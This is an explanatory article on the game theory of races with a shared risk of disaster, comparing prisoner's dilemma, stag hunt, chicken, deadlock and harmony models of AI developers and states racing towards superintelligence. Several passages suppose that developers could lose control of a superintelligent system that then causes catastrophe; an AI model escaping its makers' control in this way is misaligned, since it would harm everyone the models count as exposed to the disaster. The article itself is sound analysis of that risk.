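# Cooperation and defection in races with a shared risk of disaster

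## What makes a race with a shared disaster different from other games

In a race with a shared risk of disaster, each player gains by getting ahead of its rivals, and the quickest way to get ahead is to neglect safety. That neglect can cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including careful players. States building a dangerous weapon or firms developing a hazardous technology can be in such a race. These races are a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

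Game theorists have studied the clash between individual and common interest since 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Economists have long modeled races to invent. Work that combines the two is much newer, and most of it concerns developers of artificial intelligence. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow development so that safety research can catch up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

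### One race in numbers

In a simple example, two equally skilled laboratories are developing the same technology. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint (running every safety test) and racing (skipping tests to save time). If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one races, it always finishes first. Finishing first is worth 100, and finishing second is worth 50 because the second laboratory can still use the technology. A disaster happens only if the winner raced, with a probability of 20%, and leaves both laboratories with 0. The numbers are arbitrary, but the rules simplify a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where the danger depends only on the winner's carelessness and a disaster gives every team 0.

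A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player. When chance is involved, the payoff is an average weighted by probability. If both laboratories are careful, each gets 100 half the time and 50 the other half, for a payoff of 75. If only one laboratory races, it gets 0.8 × 100 = 80 and its rival gets 0.8 × 50 = 40. If both race, each gets 0.8 × 75 = 60. In each cell below, the first number is laboratory A's payoff and the second is laboratory B's.

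| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 75, 75 | 40, 80 |
| A races | 80, 40 | 60, 60 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other player does. If B restrains, A's best response is to race, which gives it 80 rather than 75. If B races, A's best response is still to race, which gives it 60 rather than 40. Racing is a dominant choice for both laboratories, meaning it is best whatever the other does.

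A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium because a laboratory that switched to restraint alone would get 40 instead of 60. Mutual restraint is not, because either laboratory could gain 5 by switching to racing. So both race, and each gets 60 instead of the 75 it would get if both showed restraint. They also run a one-in-five chance of disaster.

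### Five games, four payoffs

Game theorists have letters for the four numbers a player can get in a table like this. T, the temptation, goes to a player who races alone. R, the reward, is what each gets when both restrain, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who restrains alone. In a game that people play only once, Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out, only the order of the four matters. (The sizes still count behind the scenes in a race, since the chance of disaster helps to fix the order.)

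The payoffs in the table above are ordered T > R > P > S, which defines the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects a deal. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, yet both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is best. Trust therefore doesn't help, because a laboratory that is sure its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

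Now change one thing. Suppose the laboratories have similar aims, so that each values the other's safe success at 80 instead of 50.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 90, 90 | 64, 80 |
| A races | 80, 64 | 72, 72 |

The payoff order is now R > T > P > S, which makes the game a stag hunt. In Oye's account, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them hold their places, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. Neither choice is dominant, so a laboratory's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the laboratory thinks the probability that its rival will show restraint is above 4/9, or about 44%.

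Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The original race becomes Chicken if the danger rises from 20% when one laboratory cuts corners to 60% when both do.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 75, 75 | 40, 80 |
| A races | 80, 40 | 30, 30 |

In a race with a shared disaster, T > R > S > P. Each laboratory does better to race if its rival holds back, but because mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, it does better to hold back if its rival races. If neither laboratory randomises, there are two equilibria, and in each of them one laboratory races while the other holds back. Each laboratory would therefore like to convince the other that it will not stop racing. Biologists often call this the snowdrift game.

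Oye expects more cooperation in the stag hunt and in chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma. The hunters all prefer the stag to anything else and the drivers fear the crash, so both have less reason to defect.

Two further games contain no dilemma. In deadlock, the players would rather both race than both hold back. The original race becomes a deadlock if finishing early makes the technology worth 50% more to both winner and loser while the danger stays at 20%.

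| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 75, 75 | 60, 120 |
| A races | 120, 60 | 90, 90 |

The payoffs are ordered T > P > R > S. A laboratory does best when it races and the other slows down (T), next best when both race (P), worse when both slow down (R), and worst when it slows down and the other races (S). Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other laboratory does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here, however, an agreement to slow down would leave both laboratories worse off.

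Harmony is the opposite case. Let a single racer bring a 40% chance of disaster and two racers an 80% chance.

| Harmony | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 75, 75 | 30, 60 |
| A races | 60, 30 | 15, 15 |

Restraint is now dominant, so each laboratory holds back out of self-interest. Oye's test for harmony is stricter, requiring that players prefer cooperating alone to defecting alone (S > T). A race with a shared disaster can hardly pass this test, since the disaster harms both players equally and the racer also gets the prize. Dominant restraint (R > T and S > P) is the more useful mark of harmony in these games.

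Deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside because everybody races in both. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts assume a prisoner's dilemma too quickly. Wagner advises them to suspect deadlock first when they see conflict, and only then to ask why the parties missed a common interest. The advice applies to experiments too. In the main race experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), the payoffs of a single round form a deadlock (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1, S = 0.6), and only the danger that builds up over the whole race can turn the game into a dilemma.

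Descriptions of real situations seldom specify the payoffs. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three games on average. They had told the model to be generous in matching, so the figure overstates the ambiguity. Still, a verbal description of a race usually fits more than one order of T, R, P and S, so anyone who calls a given race a prisoner's dilemma needs to argue for those payoffs.

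### Who bears the disaster

The laboratories in the race above face a shared risk, because a disaster caused by either one ruins both. Conitzer (2026) gives an everyday example in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. Two tenants who like candles live in the two halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and either tenant lights a candle, everything both of them own burns. Not lighting candles therefore doesn't protect a tenant whose neighbour lights one.

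Private risk falls only on the player who took it. For example, a firm might rush an untested product to market and go bankrupt when the product fails, while its careful competitor is unaffected. The laboratories' race would become a private-risk race if just one rule changed, so that when a winner that raced suffers a disaster, only that winner drops to 0 and the other laboratory keeps its 50.

| Private risk | B restrains | B races |
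|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 75, 75 | 50, 80 |
| A races | 80, 50 | 65, 65 |

With private risk, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the incentives are different. A laboratory that restrains itself against a racing rival gets 50, compared with 40 under shared risk, because its own caution keeps it out of danger. It therefore gains only 15 by racing against that rival, compared with 20 under shared risk. Private risk gives each laboratory a selfish reason for caution, whatever its rival does. That reason is weaker under shared risk, because caution cannot protect a laboratory from a disaster its rival causes. But shared risk also gives each laboratory an extra stake in the other's restraint, and so a reason to bargain, reassure or threaten.

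The difference matters for interpreting the evidence because much of the best-known work uses private risk, where a setback hits only the players who ignored safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), whose model many later ones follow, uses this rule, as does *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020). Fernández Domingos and Han also used private risk in their experiment and list it among the study's limitations. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats that experiment with language models as players and keeps the rule.

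Han and colleagues argue that their main results survive when the participants share the setback. They report no change for short races, but in long races they found that sharing made individual players more inclined to take the risk. Results from private-risk races are therefore good evidence about how competition tempts players to take risks and how players respond to a rival's move. They are weaker evidence about how much restraint to expect when one player's haste can ruin everyone, and the arithmetic above gives no reason to think these results always overstate restraint or always understate it.

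Players share the risk of disaster in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Conitzer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Players also share the risk in the collective-risk dilemma, an experimental game in which a group must jointly pay a target sum or risk losing all it has left.

### Public goods games and patent races

Shared danger also appears in public goods games, where each member of a group decides whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* uses the example of national defence, where each citizen would most like the others to pay while he does not, and the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues group public goods games with races because private and common interests conflict in both, and they expect their findings to carry over.

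The temptation to defect has a different source, though. A citizen who does not pay benefits from keeping his money regardless of how much his neighbours have, whereas a racer wants to be ahead. Fudenberg and Koh build this into their profit formula, in which a firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β are both above zero. The rival's progress therefore cuts the firm's profit even if no disaster ever comes. In the laboratories' race, the temptation comes entirely from relative position. If second place were worth 100, the same as first, two careful laboratories would get 100 each and racing would bring either of them only 80, so neither would have any reason to skip a test.

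Not every model called a race depends on the players' rank. In one version of Conitzer's game, where rank is irrelevant, a player gets a benefit of 1 from proceeding, gets nothing from the other's proceeding, and suffers the same expected damage for each player who proceeds. This is a reversed public goods game, in which the players jointly produce a harm, and its results need not hold for a contest over one prize.

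An ordinary patent race also rewards position, but the worst that can happen to a firm is to lose. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s to study how competition affects the speed of research, and Fudenberg and Koh observe that these models lack a disaster common to all the firms. When a shared disaster is possible, a firm can do worse than lose. A laboratory that sees its rival about to finish safely can expect a payoff of 50, but it risks that 50 if it skips tests to catch up.

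How much this holds a player back depends on how bad it is to lose. Armstrong and colleagues give a team 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The enmity between the teams, e, runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as the disaster. They leave aside teams that would prefer the disaster to a rival's success. The two laboratories have an enmity of 0.5, and each would gain 5 by racing against a careful rival. If the enmity were 1 and the danger still 20%, second place would be worth nothing, mutual restraint would bring each laboratory only 50, and the gain from racing would rise to 30.

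Changing the payoffs can thus move such players from racing to restraint or back. These payoffs include the size of the danger, the value of second place and the reward for being ahead. Information can also change what players do. In a stag hunt, a player acts on its guess about its rival. In a contest over one prize, a team that knows how strong its rivals are also knows whether skipping a test would win it the race. The third factor is repetition. The two laboratories choose once and never meet again, so neither can retaliate if the other races, and neither loses anything later by defecting now. Oye's list of what favours cooperation also includes payoffs and repetition, but has the number of players instead of information.

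## How the size of the shared risk decides which game is played

Conitzer's game leaves out rank and varies only the size of the danger. Conitzer wrote it after an October 2026 meeting about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one. Some people at the meeting called the choice to start that process a prisoner's dilemma, and others disagreed. The game lets him work out when each side would be right.

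### From deadlock to harmony

Two players each decide once whether to race, meaning to start the risky process. Racing earns the racer 1 but adds an expected damage of r to each player, where r is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If nobody races, both get 0. A player who races alone gets 1 − r and leaves the other with −r. If both race, each earns 1 and suffers the damage twice, for 1 − 2r.

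| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −r, 1 − r |
| A races | 1 − r, −r | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r |

Racing changes A's payoff from 0 to 1 − r if B restrains, and from −r to 1 − 2r if B races. The gain is 1 − r either way, so racing is dominant when r is below 1 and restraint is dominant when r is above 1. But the players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint only if 1 − 2r is above 0, so r must be below 1/2.

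At r = 1/4, both players race and each gets 1/2. Neither would want an agreement to stop, so the game is deadlock. At r = 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by racing whatever the other does, yet both finish at −1/2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, a player who races loses 1/2 even if the other holds back, so both hold back without a treaty.

The dilemma arises at intermediate values of r because a racer bears only half of the damage it does. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the benefit outweighs that half but not the whole. Because r measures the damage relative to the benefit, doubling both leaves r unchanged, and the players face the same game.

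Conitzer assumes that a player gets nothing from the other's race, and remarks that a different number would not affect his argument. A different number would not change the upper boundary, where self-interest alone stops a player from racing, but it would move the lower one. Suppose each player's race reduces its rival's payoff by c, in addition to the danger it creates. Mutual racing then gives each player 1 − c − 2r, and the players regret it once r is above (1 − c)/2, so more rivalry makes them regret racing at lower levels of danger. If c = 1, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, every danger between 0 and 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma.

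### More players

Conitzer considers only two players, but the same reasoning works for any number. With n players, racing still adds 1 to a player's payoff and subtracts r, whatever the others do, so racing is dominant up to r = 1. If all n race, each gets 1 − nr, which is below 0 when r is above 1/n. The dilemma therefore exists when r is between 1/n and 1. The lower limit is 0.5 with two players, 0.1 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. With ten players and r = 0.2, each player gains 0.8 by racing, but if all ten race, each ends up with −1.

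Adding players can lead to a race even if the total danger stays the same, since ten small projects might be no more dangerous together than two big ones. Suppose the total damage is 3 if everyone races. With two players, each racer adds 1.5, which is more than the benefit of 1, so neither races. With ten players, each racer adds only 0.3, so all of them race and each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2. No single player's restraint removes enough of the danger to be worth the lost benefit.

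### When one disaster is enough

So far, two racers have created twice the risk of one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, the case of the flammable house, in which either every such process ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which. A second racer then adds no danger, so two racers get 1 − r each instead of 1 − 2r.

| Risks do not add up, r = 3/2 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
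| A restrains | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| A races | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria here. A player whose rival is racing faces the full danger either way, so it does better to race and collect the benefit. The game is a stag hunt, except that a racer gets the same payoff, −1/2, whether or not the other player races. A player expects to do better by restraining only if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above 1/r, which is two thirds in this case. At r = 10, the threshold is one in ten.

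The game is also no longer a prisoner's dilemma, at r = 3/2 or at any other value of r, because racing is never both dominant and worse for the two players than mutual restraint. When r is below 1, racing is dominant, but two racers now get 1 − r, which is more than the 0 they would get from restraint.

Conitzer suspects that reality lies between his two extremes. If the second racer adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, a stag hunt between 1 and 2, and harmony above 2. How much damage the second racer adds depends on what causes the disaster. If each project has an independent 10% chance of disaster, two projects have a 19% chance, nearly the sum of the two, and the game is a stag hunt only for r between 1 and about 1.11. The stag hunt covers a wide range of r only if the rivals' projects would fail for the same hidden reason.

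Even where mutual racing is an equilibrium, Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up there, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours always lit tiny candles and the house never burned, so even now that the shops have only large candles, each neighbour still expects the other to light one. He thinks AI developers may be in a similar position, because they are used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious methods.

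### When one rival is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the players are equals. They ask whether a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at practically all economically relevant mental work, could serve the self-interest of two competing states. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. If a state that paused wins, there is no disaster. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of one. (Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any level of safety in between.)

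Four quantities determine the rest of the game. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, W, is the same as enmity. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W. The cost of catastrophe, C, sets the payoff from a disaster, which is −C for each state. A disaster can therefore be much worse than any defeat, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues rule out. Technological uncertainty, σ, is the opposite of decisiveness. When σ is small, a slight lead almost settles who wins.

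If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. At σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two states are equally matched.

Roussel and colleagues derive the cost C at which each state would switch from racing to pausing, once for a rival that pauses and once for a rival that races. Putting numbers into their formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, gives these equilibria:

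| Leader's head start | Both race | Both pausing and both racing are stable | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

The four regions are called Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. When the states are equal, Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma and Trust is a stag hunt. When they are unequal, Preemption also includes cases where the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard won't.

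Subversion has no counterpart in a game between equals. With a head start of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both sides pause. Racing against a pausing laggard would raise that to 97%, but nearly every outcome would then carry a 15% chance of disaster. The leader therefore does better to pause, even if disaster is no worse than defeat. The laggard wins only 12% of the time if both pause, and racing raises that to 38%. Because racing can cause disaster only if the racer wins, the laggard adds less than six percentage points to the chance of disaster by racing. So the laggard, which has less to lose, races, and at middling values of C the leader still prefers pausing to racing back. Trust also seems to matter most between close rivals, since in this example the Trust region disappears once the head start passes about 0.13.

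Lower stakes and less decisive contests both favour pausing. For equal states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the value of C at which mutual pausing becomes stable from 1.59 to 0.81. Raising σ to 0.2 has about the same effect on that threshold, and the value of C at which pausing becomes the only equilibrium falls from 8.86 to 2.16.

The model is less about a moratorium than the paper's title suggests, because "pausing" in it amounts to careful development. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, yet in their formulas one of the two states always wins, even if both pause. The 15% is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from surveys in which AI researchers gave their overall odds of very bad outcomes, but the model uses it as the extra danger from racing and sets the danger after a pause to zero. A smaller figure makes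 restraint harder. At 5%, C must reach 2.93 before mutual pausing is stable between equal states.

They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Most of this shows that more people are worried, but it is little evidence of how governments weigh a disaster against a rival's victory, which is what C measures.

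### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

Several recent works argue that the race to build highly capable AI is a stag hunt, which they often call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and put survival first. They argue that a rival would then see the project as a mortal threat and might attack it. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability that makes it decisive would leave them little time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would have the means to seize power at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds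 superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This assumes that the first number in each cell of their table is the second state's payoff. If it were the first state's, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

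In another of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop it, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would also hold back. This is still a trust problem, but solving it would take very good inspections. How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order.

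*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a formula for the level of risk at which one game changes into the other. If neither side builds the technology, both get 0. A side that builds alone wins the prize unless it loses control, which happens with probability p and ruins both sides. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt, when p is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad the disaster is. This threshold is 50% if the disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

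In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental task.) They first cut mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race. They then cut racing alone to 3 because of doubts about the prize, and finally raise mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. These changes make the game a stag hunt.

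Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the order of these payoffs. The first cut to the payoff for mutual racing doesn't change the game, since 4, 3, 1, 0 is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second makes the two lowest payoffs equal, so racing is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. Only the last step, the added value of cooperation, gives a state a positive reason to match its rival's restraint. The dangers of racing have surprisingly little effect because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply them only when both sides race, though a lone racer could cause many of the same disasters. Lowering the lone racer's payoff too would have made their case stronger.

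Two papers instead model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a one-shot game where each sabotages the other, though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root suggests that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could make cooperation possible. Both papers are close to those that treat the race as a problem of trust, since in both a large enough danger improves the prospects for restraint.

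In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the only equilibrium is for every player to accelerate, even though all of them would prefer coordinated restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a player's decision to deploy or delay.

### What restraint would preserve

Part of the disagreement is about what happens when both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI. Restraint in their game means developing it more carefully, and a careful country can still lose. Katzke and Futerman, like the LessWrong post, assume that nobody builds AGI if both sides hold back.

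*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Suppose a government thinks defeat is as bad as disaster. If somebody is bound to win, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, then C = 0 and equal states race. If mutual restraint means that nobody builds, fear of defeat alone cannot create a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to fear defeat.

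The worse defeat is, the more a side must trust its rival before holding back. In this example, which uses the post's formulas, the chance of losing control is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If defeat is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If defeat is five times as bad, it must be at least 71% confident.

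A lasting freeze is a strong assumption, though. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. For similar reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that threats of sabotage could do more than delay superintelligence. So the stag hunt may describe the next few years better than the next few decades.

### How large the prize and the danger are

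Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, thinks that a developer months behind could stay behind for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it. If ability grows in many small steps, a developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and rivals can stay close by stealing models or sabotaging the leader. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Nobody has evidence that settles this, but a rival that believes it can gain a decisive advantage can race for one even if it is wrong.

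Katzke and Futerman's central point is that the sudden leap that would make the technology decisive would also make it hard to control, so a bigger prize may bring a bigger danger. That alone doesn't change which game is played, because Conitzer's r stays the same if prize and danger grow together. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also requires that states care mainly about survival and gain little from dominating others. A government that wants dominance for its own sake could accept everything they say about danger and still have an r below 1.

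Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. If she is right, r may already be above 1. Companies are visibly racing, but that would not refute her, since players can misjudge their own payoffs.

### Whether a rival's race makes restraint pointless

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. The harm from a catastrophe falls on all players alike, so it appears in every payoff and cancels out when a player compares its options. A larger danger therefore makes deployment worse for everybody without changing the incentive to deploy. This widens what the paper calls the suicide region, the conditions in which rational players deploy despite an expected loss.

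The cost of the disaster cancels out of A's decision only if the disaster is equally likely whatever A does. This is true when somebody else will deploy regardless and a second deployment adds no danger. In Conitzer's flammable house, if B races, A gets −r by restraining and 1 − r by racing, so the difference is 1 however large r is. If B restrains, A can prevent the disaster by restraining too, so the difference is 1 − r and A has reason to care how bad the disaster would be.

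*The Tragedy of Productivity* similarly assumes that restraint brings a certain and immediate loss of sovereignty or market position, while catastrophe is only possible and distant, so cautious players race to avoid the certain loss. But that loss is certain only if the rival is certain to race.

Even then, holding back can be the better choice. If a second racer adds half as much damage as the first, joining the race does a player r/2 in damage and brings a gain of 1, so staying out is better once r is above 2. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still beat an equally matched racer 18% of the time, and a safe winner prevents the disaster. Pausing to keep that chance is worthwhile only if C is above 8.86, so the disaster must be far worse for a state to hold back against a racer than against a careful rival.

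It is disputed whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to get there first, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States created and promoted most of the story that it is. Critics of a moratorium point to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't show that the country is racing, though the lack of public signs is not strong evidence of restraint, especially if a race would encourage secrecy. The writer Hunter Ash argues that a rival could build the system secretly and switch it on, and that retaliation would then come too late. The LessWrong post written to rebut Ash argues that the game still has a stable outcome in which both sides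 pause, but concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that will race no matter what. They consider such a rival unrealistic and argue that a state makes its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. That argument fails in a game where both sides choose once, without seeing each other's choice, because neither choice can influence the other. It holds only if the rival can see what the state is doing and still has time to respond.

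## How much safety rivals give up when they race for one prize

So far, each player could only race or hold back, but a laboratory can also run half of its safety tests, or nine tenths of them. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how far each of several teams racing to build the first AI would cut safety before a further cut stopped benefiting it.

### Safety as a matter of degree

In their race, each of n teams has a capability c, which is how fast it would progress without any precautions. Capabilities are independent, and every value between 0 and µ is equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity, and 0 if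 there is a disaster.

Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and safety 0.6, so it scores 0.2. It loses to a less capable team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their staff and budgets but not how hard the problem was. (They find that teams which know their own strength, or everyone's, run a higher risk.)

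To find the equilibrium, suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the team's score by ε, which changes the result only if the team's capability is less than ε below its best rival's. The team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains the team es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ.

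The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case, the cut in safety makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team's average loss from this added risk is therefore ε/n.

The team stops cutting when gain and loss are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Above this level, every team does better by cutting a little more. Below it, every team does better by adding some safety back, because a win that will probably end in disaster is hardly worth chasing. If µ is at least en, all teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which gives these figures:

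| Chance of disaster | µ = 0.5 | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The teams gain nothing from this danger, because they all cut safety by the same amount and each still wins with probability 1/n. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

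The range of capability, µ, matters because dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, that gain exceeds the largest possible difference in capability. If µ is 10, the gain is a tenth of the range, and recklessness seldom decides the race. As µ approaches 0, the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues see little hope of changing µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though they suggest steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less.

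Halving enmity, e, halves what a team gains by overtaking a rival, and so doubles the safety it chooses, up to the maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety, because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. In a race of five, each team wins only one time in five, but a small cut in safety is as likely to win it the race as in a race of two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging projects to merge.

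That advice depends on capabilities being spread evenly. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, with many weak teams and a few very strong ones, each additional rival also makes a small cut in safety less likely to decide the race, and the two effects cancel. The equilibrium is then s = m/e for any number of teams, where m is the average capability.

### Racing although the technology brings an expected loss

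*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI brings doom. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they race even though they expect to lose.

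A small race with invented numbers has the same pattern. Each firm spends a share v of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of finishing in any short period is proportional to what it spends on speed, and if it finishes first, the chance of disaster is v. A safe win pays 1, a rival's safe win pays 0, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future, and k stands for a firm's resources relative to its discount rate. In equilibrium, with n firms,

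k(3n − 1)v² − [(n − 1)k − 4]v − 1 = 0.

| Firms | Chance of disaster, k = 1 | Chance of disaster, k = 10 | Expected payoff on arrival, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.14 |

With five well-funded firms, each has a 20% chance of winning and faces a 28% chance of disaster, so its expected payoff when the technology arrives is 0.2 × 0.72 − 0.28 = −0.14. All five would prefer that the technology never arrived. But a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the other four, with no chance at the prize. Its expected payoff would fall to about −0.28, so it stays in. A firm with no rivals would never continue at a loss, because it could stop and get 0.

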